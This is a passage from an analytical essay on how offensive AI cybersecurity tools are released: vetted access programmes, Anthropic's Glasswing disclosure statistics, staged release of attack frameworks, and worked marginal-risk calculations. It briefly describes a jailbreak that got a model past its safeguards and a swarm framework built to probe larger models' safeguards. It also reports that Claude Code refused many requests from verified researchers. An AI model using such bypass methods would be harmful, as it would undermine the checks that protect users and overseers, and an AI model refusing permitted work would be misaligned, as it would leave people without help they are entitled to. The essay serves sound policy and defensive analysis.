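OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity and companies can request access for a team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI later added higher access levels for people who provide more proof that they work in cyber defence. These users can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI first offered to a limited number of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

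OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still forbids verified users from, among other things, stealing data, creating malware and doing destructive or unauthorised testing. The malware rule could hinder honest testers, who sometimes need realistic malicious code for an approved test. The application form for another programme, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, asks for extra identification and a professional reason for using the models. OpenAI says on the form that it does not expect these measures to stop all misuse.

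That is a reasonable expectation. An identity check can confirm that an applicant works for a testing company, but not what the applicant will do next month. Its main advantage is that the provider knows whom to cut off, and perhaps whom to report to the police. The provider can cut off access because the model stays on its servers.

### Thousands of reports and few repairs

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on the flaws its models find in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

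| What Anthropic counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those companies | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A separate public ledger tracks individual flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count of its entries by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws they know about, or about 12% using Anthropic's figure of 629 patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that Anthropic's figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if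 the ledger does not yet mark it as fixed.

Both shares are low, but the public figures cover only open-source projects. They exclude repairs that Microsoft or Cisco makes to its own products with Mythos. Open-source projects may well be the slowest part of Glasswing, since many have few people to handle reports.

Garrity's harshest numbers also need some correction. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were not very dangerous, or that maintainers fixed them in time. VulnCheck sells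 data about vulnerabilities, as KIberblick notes, so it has some commercial interest in the argument.

The complaint about maintainers' workload is much stronger. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public because of what the project calls an "avalanche" of reports. This saves work but lets attackers read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

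Maintainers had struggled with the volume from early on. In a May update quoted by longform.social, Anthropic said that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unpatched, though, and Anthropic now publishes the details of each flaw once its disclosure period ends.

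Checking reports before sending them seems to help. KIberblick's own scanning project verifies each flaw and includes a reproducible demonstration with each report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. But checking takes time, and Anthropic says human review is already the limit on how fast it discloses flaws. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

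### What a head start is worth

Suppose a new tool can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and maintainers fix 100 a month. After a three-month head start, attackers get the tool and 700 flaws are still open. If r is the number of repairs a month and t is the length of the head start in months, the number left open is:

1,000 − r × t

Extending the head start to nine months would leave 100 vulnerabilities open, as would keeping it at three months and tripling the repair rate. Funding maintainers can therefore do as much as a longer delay, without keeping the tool from anyone. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces a $35 million fund for open-source security.

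The example treats all flaws as equally dangerous. The head start is worth more than the number 700 suggests if maintainers fix the 300 most dangerous flaws first, and less if users are slow to install the patches.

The rate of 100 a month is close to the actual patching rate in the open-source part of Glasswing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for 22 May, when it had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November the numbers were 5,087 and 629, or about 650 new reports and 99 patches a month. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some of those reports are false alarms, so the real backlog is smaller, but a few more months of exclusive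 access would not have cleared it.

Waiting also deprives legitimate users outside the programme of the tool. Suppose each flaw fixed before release prevents $20,000 of harm, and the excluded users lose $1.5 million of benefit a month. With 100 fixes a month, each month of delay prevents $2 million of harm, for a net gain of $500,000. With 50 fixes, it prevents only $1 million, for a net loss of $500,000. The same delay can therefore be worthwhile if a security team is busy fixing the software, but a mistake if nobody is.

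The head start also ends as soon as attackers get an equally good tool. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, some attackers could have found the same flaws while Anthropic was choosing its partners, and the exclusive period gave less protection than it appeared to.

### Why frameworks are harder to stage

GPT-2 came in four sizes, and copying the larger ones took expertise and expensive computing. Agent frameworks have no natural series of sizes to release in stages. They are also small; cochise, for example, has 630 lines of code. A skilled programmer can often rebuild such a framework from a paper that describes it, without training a model, so publishing the paper first and the code later mainly delays novices.

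Vetted access is also weaker when users receive the software itself. Anthropic can close a Glasswing partner's account, but a framework developer can't take back code it has already sent out. Cobalt Strike leaked despite checks on its buyers, and ThreatBook's verified edition of CyberStrikeAI could leak too. The closest equivalent to Glasswing would be a framework that runs only on the developer's servers. The developer could make customers prove that they control a system before the agent attacks it, for instance by placing a verification code on it. But someone would have to pay for the computing, and security testing companies may not want to reveal their clients' weaknesses to another business.

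A limited trial with a few testing companies could still measure the framework's benefits, but it would show almost nothing about misuse, because the developer would have picked users unlikely to misuse it.

A public first stage could reveal misuse, but probably not quickly enough, so a lack of reports during a short stage is poor evidence that the next one is safe. About seven weeks passed between the first known attacks with ARTEX and CrowdStrike's report on them. A developer who had released a limited version and waited a month might not have heard of any misuse.

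OpenAI's partners could also test the largest GPT-2 before the public got it, because OpenAI had already built it. Framework developers lack this advantage, since a framework's most powerful future version may depend on a model that another company has not yet trained.

### Releasing agents according to what they can do

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kind of staging in which defenders build strong offensive agents first and learn from them. Zhuo and colleagues argue, as Murphy and Stone do, that agents remove the shortage of skilled labour that used to limit attacks. They want defenders to go first because safeguards in commercial models don't stop people who run their own models.

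Under the proposal, developers would test each version of an agent on standard hacking tasks and use its score to assign it a tier, which would determine where and how it could operate. Offensive agents would work only in audited "cyber ranges", isolated copies of real systems where tools are limited and nobody can secretly alter the logs. Developers would then use the records of successful attacks to produce patches, tests and separate defensive agents, and would release only the defensive agents to the public.

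This is a better plan than releasing an attack agent and watching for trouble, because the dangerous part stays contained while defenders benefit from what it finds. But the plan depends heavily on the tests. Zhuo and colleagues list the best published scores on four tests of generating attacks, which range from 0.2% to 54.5%, so an agent could be placed in very different tiers depending on which test the developer chose. They also acknowledge that existing tests leave out important skills, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

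A framework's score would also go out of date whenever users connected a much better model. A higher score might then justify a stricter tier, but the developer could not move a published framework into it.

Offensive and defensive agents are also less clearly separated than Zhuo and colleagues suggest. They would let the defensive agents detect flaws as well as repair them, so attackers could use those agents to find flaws, as they could use the AI Cyber Challenge systems.

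Zhuo and colleagues themselves argue that access controls fail once a capability is widespread, because even restricted models can leak or be rebuilt. Their cyber ranges are therefore best seen as a way to gain time, which helps only if the patches and defensive agents reach users before attackers develop similar capabilities.

### Defenders who are left out

Zhuo and colleagues do not address the objection that small defenders would be excluded. A bank can pay for an isolated copy of its network and specialists to run an offensive agent in it, but a ten-person software company or a rural hospital usually can't. Glasswing had a similar problem at first, since its named partners included some of the world's richest companies. Those companies already have good security teams and tools, whereas a small organisation may have no decent substitute and so gain more from access.

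Restricted access can still help people who don't have it. If Microsoft uses Mythos to repair Windows, a hospital gets the patch too. Anthropic also offers its OSS Scanner free to open-source projects, and OpenAI says it wants to use objective criteria to reach legitimate users of all sizes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. These measures help only partly, because a Windows patch doesn't change the hospital's default passwords, and a small firm may find it harder than a large one to supply references and paperwork. Approval doesn't guarantee full access either. Claude Code refused many requests from the MobileCybench researchers, whom Anthropic had verified.

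The company that makes a tool also chooses who can examine it, so researchers may fear losing their place if they report an unflattering result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could choose who gets early access, which would reduce that fear. For cybersecurity tools, such a board could also reserve places for hospitals, schools and small companies. OpenAI has given GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testing bodies in the US and UK, as SecurityBrief UK reports, but those bodies evaluate the model and don't decide who else may use it.

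A board would be especially useful to independent framework developers, who have no staff to check applicants. If a national cybersecurity agency kept a list of verified small organisations, a developer could offer them a trial without investigating each one. The developer would still need to stop the code from leaking, and a hosted service would protect it better than a promise not to share it.

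## The marginal-risk test, from open model weights to agent frameworks

A board that chose who gets early access to a tool would still need a standard for deciding when to release it to everyone. In the debate over open model weights, the usual standard is marginal risk, the risk a release adds compared with what people can already do without it. The US government relied on this standard in 2024 when it decided not to restrict open weights, and researchers now use similar reasoning to justify publishing attack frameworks. Marginal risk is a good way to organise the evidence about a release, but it can mislead developers who count only the harm or pick a baseline that suits them.

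### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed the test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* because much of the argument about open models did not compare their risks with those of existing technology. An open model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia, for example, adds little risk, however alarming its answer looks. They divided the analysis into six steps and applied them to software that finds flaws automatically. The right-hand column contains updated answers for an offensive agent framework in late 2026.

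| Step | Open models in 2024 | An offensive agent framework in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and the attackers | Individuals, small groups or states use a model to find flaws | The same people automate whole attacks, and novices may join them |
| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have fuzzers and Metasploit | They also have several free agent frameworks |
| Describe the existing defences | Layers of protection, testing by defenders, bug bounties | Much the same, but AI-written reports are overwhelming some maintainers |
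| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model | CISA reports faster and wider attacks, but nobody has measured what one framework adds |
| Judge how well defences can adapt | Models can improve fuzzers and explain malware | Agents can write patches, but people have to check and install them |
| State the assumptions | Defenders will have better tools and will invest in using them | Many small organisations do neither |

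Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but a lot in making fake sexual images of real people. They also checked seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. An incomplete analysis may still be right, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase risk.

They acknowledge that the six steps are not enough to decide on a release, because the steps include no way to weigh added risk against added benefit or to account for what is lost by not releasing. This matters a lot when a framework helps legitimate and malicious users equally, because if similar tools are already available, releasing it adds less benefit as well as less harm.

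The answer also depends on whether an analyst compares an open model with older technology or with a closed model whose provider monitors for misuse. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that monitoring helps much when people use a model to find flaws, because searching for flaws isn't necessarily misuse and a provider would struggle to tell a tester from a criminal.

### NTIA's decision to monitor

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, applied the idea to national policy in July 2024. President Biden had ordered a report on open model weights, and the agency received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk or benefit as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

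- It is greater when a model's weights are open than when they are closed.
- It is greater than the risk or benefit from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models people can already download.

NTIA improved on the six steps by counting benefits the same way as risks. The condition about future releases is practical because no government can recall published weights, but it also means that every release raises the baseline for the next.

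NTIA found it unclear how much open models add to the risk of cyberattacks. Hacking tools had been getting easier to use for years, so open models might only continue the trend, and some hackers might not bother to change their methods. NTIA thought open models might help attackers most in the near term with phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages).

NTIA considered restricting, monitoring, or promoting open weights, and chose monitoring. The government would collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and restrict some models later if the risks sufficiently outweighed the benefits. NTIA thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good.

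That was a reasonable decision in 2024, but it depended on monitoring capacity that NTIA admitted the government did not have. NTIA also warned that evidence for a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model was public. This problem is worse for agent frameworks, since attackers were using ARTEX within about three weeks. NTIA suggested watching closed models for early signs, because open models tend to catch up within months or years. A government could watch commercial penetration-testing agents for the same reason.

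NTIA also cautioned that distributing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist. The people who kept ARTEX online after its withdrawal used an excuse much like the reasoning NTIA cautioned against.

### What has changed since 2024

US policy has become stricter for closed models and less clear for open ones. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the White House showed companies the details on 4 August. Developers would voluntarily submit closed US models with the most advanced hacking abilities, while US open-weight models would be exempt unless their abilities increased sharply. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

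Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all. By mid-October the government still had not published the rules, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed whether they would cover open-weight models among the unanswered questions. The Business Software Alliance is lobbying lawmakers to preserve access to these models, partly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). All these accounts concern tests of models, so a framework such as ARTEX would presumably fall outside the rules.

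The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats marginal risk as one approach to open weights, but warns that it is hard to estimate and that small increases can add up across releases. The report puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

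*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) uses the marginal-risk test to decide how much checking a model needs. It recommends the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and light checks for those well behind. This saves effort, but it may understate the risk from a model slightly behind, because an attacker banned by closed providers can still download it.

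A dispute in June 2026 led to a more careful definition of prior availability. The US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone until the government relented on 30 June. Anthropic believed the government had acted because a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) got a model to find software flaws. It replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

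Anthropic then drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. Framework developers could usefully adopt these conditions, which are much stricter than requiring only that criminals can get something similar elsewhere.

### The argument for releasing a swarm-attack framework

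Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) describe that dispute in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. Their own framework coordinates a swarm of small language models that test the safeguards of larger models and look for flaws in software. They considered vetting its users or releasing it in stages, but decided to publish the code openly, "though not without reservation". They will share the harmful answers they obtained from another model only with researchers who ask.

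Riegler and colleagues argue that the framework adds little to what attackers can do, because anyone who can read the paper and run a small model could rebuild it. Their results make this doubtful for novices. The full framework found all nine flaws planted in a small test program, while the same model without the hand-made parts could not prove any of them by crashing the program. They accept that a typical attacker lacks the expertise to build such a framework, but also say that frameworks "become commodity once published". Publication would therefore remove part of the barrier that they count on to keep the added risk low.

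The framework may still add little over other free software, because Riegler and colleagues tuned it on that one test program and conventional analysis tools did almost all of the work. Comparing the framework with its own model does not settle the question. They would need to compare it with the best free alternative on programs it had not been tuned on. Anthropic's statement about the June jailbreak doesn't help much either, because it concerned particular flaws and a different system.

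Riegler and colleagues also argue that a gate would make independent testers depend on the AI companies they test. That would be a serious problem if Anthropic or OpenAI ran the gate, but a university could run it instead. Riegler and colleagues already plan to handle requests for the harmful answers, so they could presumably handle requests for the code too. Outsiders can check many of the paper's figures from its logs without running the framework, but they need the framework to test new models.

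A better argument, much like the one for CAI, is that restricting access would be hardest on small organisations, while well-funded attackers could manage without the framework. It too leaves out amateur attackers.

Finally, they say that a gate only delays attackers, and that the delay also hurts defenders. Their own experiment supports this. They tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in January 2026, and newer models had replaced both by mid-year. A long delay could leave buyers without independent tests of the models they are choosing between. But the argument doesn't show whether defenders or attackers would lose more from waiting. The public release has to wait for the paper's publication anyway, and a few outside testers could use that time to measure what the framework adds.

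Riegler and colleagues themselves give the best argument for caution, which is that a developer's tests show only what that developer got a model to do, and someone with a better framework may get it to do more. The same limit applies to tests of their own framework, because other people can improve it or connect it to stronger models. Open release may still be the right choice for a research tool tuned on one tiny program, but they have not shown that releasing it adds little risk.

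### Small steps from a rising baseline

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two ways to measure added risk. A developer can compare a new model with the technology of an earlier year such as 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. If every developer makes the second comparison, each release can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose developers publish any framework that raises attackers' success rate by less than 10%, and ten frameworks in a row each raise it by 8%. Nobody breaks the rule, but the success rate more than doubles (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16).

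*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that judging open-weight releases against earlier ones is "a slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, some based on human performance, so growth in total risk may go unnoticed.

AI companies have written such comparisons into their safety policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published policies referred to competitors' models in some way. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. A company may also misjudge a competitor's model, since it can't see all of that model's safeguards.

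The objection is much stronger against a test that counts only harm than against one that also counts benefits. If ten releases each have a net benefit, and their effects add up, the ten together have a net benefit too. They could still do net harm together if every developer is slightly too optimistic, or if society can absorb a little harm but not a lot. For example, a hospital's security team might cope with two attacks a week but not twenty.

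Developers can partly solve this by reporting how a new framework compares with both today's free frameworks and those available on a fixed earlier date. The second comparison would show how far the field has moved, though no single developer could reverse that change. Tse and colleagues also recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend.

### When small aids combine

Adding up the effects of separate releases also fails when people use the tools together. Williams and colleagues note that two models with slightly different abilities could do more harm combined than either could alone. Attackers may also combine frameworks, since some users have run ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI together.

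Suppose an attack has three steps and an amateur has a 20% chance of completing each. The whole attack then succeeds 0.8% of the time. Three developers, one after another, publish tools that each raise a different step to 80%:

| Tools available | Chance that the attack succeeds | Added by the latest tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | – |
| One | 3.2% | 2.4 percentage points |
| Two | 12.8% | 9.6 percentage points |
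| Three | 51.2% | 38.4 percentage points |

The three tools are equally good, but the last developer seems to have done sixteen times as much damage as the first. By then, nobody can withdraw the other two tools. A developer should therefore test a framework together with the plugins and free software that people are likely to add, including some that don't exist yet but would be easy to build. Legitimate testers can also combine tools, so the benefit may grow in the same way.

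### What experts have and novices lack

The capabilities already available before a release can differ greatly from one attacker to another. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups. Ordinary users cannot retrain a model to remove its safeguards, but they can download a version that a professional team has already altered. Whether ordinary users have a capability therefore depends on whether someone has packaged it for them.

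In an invented example, ten expert attackers would each do $600,000 of harm with a framework's full uplift, and 90 novices would each do $100,000, for a total of $15 million. The experts already have 90% of the uplift and the novices have 10%. Releasing the framework therefore adds $0.6 million of harm by experts and $8.1 million by novices, or $8.7 million in total. A developer who assumed that everyone already had 90% of the uplift would expect only $1.5 million of added harm.

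Availability also depends on how much effort it takes to find a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that removing a model from sites such as GitHub creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, although determined ones can still find copies. If an old framework survives only in obscure forks, a professional criminal may therefore be able to get it when a curious teenager can't.

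### A worked decision

Suppose a developer builds an offensive framework and measures how often people complete a set of practice attacks. Legitimate testers succeed 20% of the time without an agent framework, 40% with the best one they can already get, and 60% with the new one. For people with the skills and resources of likely attackers, the figures are 10%, 18% and 50%.

The new framework gives testers and attackers equal uplift, adding 40 percentage points for each group compared with having no framework. But testers can already get 20 of those points elsewhere, while attackers can get only 8, so a is 0.5 and b is 0.2 in the net-effect model. This could happen if a commercial vendor serves testers but turns attackers away.

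In the background example, the full uplift was worth $20 million to 10,000 testers and let 100 attackers do $15 million of harm. With the measured shares, the net effect of an open release is:

(1 − 0.5) × $20 million − (1 − 0.2) × $15 million = −$2 million

Now reverse the shares, so that testers already have a fifth of the uplift and attackers have half. Criminals might be trading a pirated product that honest testers refuse to use. The result is:

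(1 − 0.2) × $20 million − (1 − 0.5) × $15 million = +$8.5 million

The code, the users and the total uplift are the same in both cases, but the developer should publish openly only in the second.

Vetted access may be better in the first case. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 testers would pass the checks, the framework has a 20% chance of leaking to all the attackers, and honest testers would not use a leaked copy. The expected benefit is $3 million and the expected harm is $2.4 million, which leaves $0.6 million to pay for the checks. If the chance of a leak is above 25%, the developer should keep the framework private. With the shares reversed, vetting would yield $3.3 million, much less than open release.

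### Rare large losses

These results also depend heavily on the harm per attacker, which is probably the hardest number to estimate. The table shows how the effect of an open release changes with that number.

| Average harm per attacker at full uplift | Testers already have half, attackers a fifth | Testers already have a fifth, attackers half |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | +$6 million | +$13.5 million |
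| $125,000 | 0 | +$9.75 million |
| $150,000 | −$2 million | +$8.5 million |
| $320,000 | −$15.6 million | 0 |
| $350,000 | −$18 million | −$1.5 million |

An average harm of $150,000 per attacker could come from 99 attackers who do $50,000 of harm each and one who does about $10 million. A developer who studied 20 of the 100 would have an 80% chance of missing the worst one. A developer who missed that attacker would estimate the average at $50,000 and expect a gain of $6 million in the first case, but the true result is a loss of $2 million.

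An unlikely disaster can turn even the favourable case into a net loss. Suppose each attacker with the full uplift also has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $200 million loss, for instance by shutting down a group of hospitals. This adds $200,000 to the average harm from each such attacker and changes the result from +$8.5 million to −$1.5 million. Since attackers already have half the uplift, the release adds about a 5% chance of the disaster. About 95% of such releases would appear successful, so a developer's good record is weak evidence that the next release is safe.

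Some developers might refuse a 5% chance of a $200 million loss even if the average result were positive. That seems reasonable, because the hospitals have not agreed to the risk and the developer could not compensate them.

### What a developer would need to measure

Before an open release, a developer would need at least rough values for each part of the calculation:

| Quantity | How to estimate it | Common mistake |
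|---|---|---|
| Uplift (u) | Run the same tasks with and without the framework, using several models | Testing only with the model that is cheapest today |
| Prior availability (a and b) | Give each group the best alternative it can really get, with novices and experts tested separately | Treating a published paper as a working tool |
| Legitimate users and their gains (N and v) | Count the additional flaws that trial users find and repair | Counting downloads or flaws that nobody fixes |
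| Malicious users and the harm they do (M and h) | Study attacks with similar frameworks and estimate the full range of losses | Using the average of a few known cases |
| Combined effects | Repeat the tests with likely plugins and other free tools | Testing the framework alone |
| Timing | Compare how soon attackers could find a substitute with how soon defenders could make repairs | Assuming that a delay helps even if nobody uses it |

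The uplift tests would have to be fairly large. In the first case of the worked example, testers already have 50% of the uplift, and the decision changes if they have less than 40%. With 100 attempts, the best alternative's measured success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the testers' share could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. About 600 attempts would reduce the margin to 4 points, just enough to distinguish a share of 50% from one of 40% if the other two success rates were known exactly. Automated tests on this scale are feasible, as David and Gervais's comparison of agent designs showed, but recruiting hundreds of human novices would be much harder.

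Developers cannot know before publishing a framework how many criminals will use it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate such numbers from historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement. To check whether one cybersecurity expert was reviewing the estimates properly, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent. A framework developer could do the same with almost no effort.

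The developer should then calculate the net effect with the lowest and highest plausible values as well as the best guesses. If the result is positive throughout the range, open release is fairly easy to defend. If it turns negative for some values, as it does in the first case when average harm passes $125,000, the developer should find out more about that number or consider vetted access.
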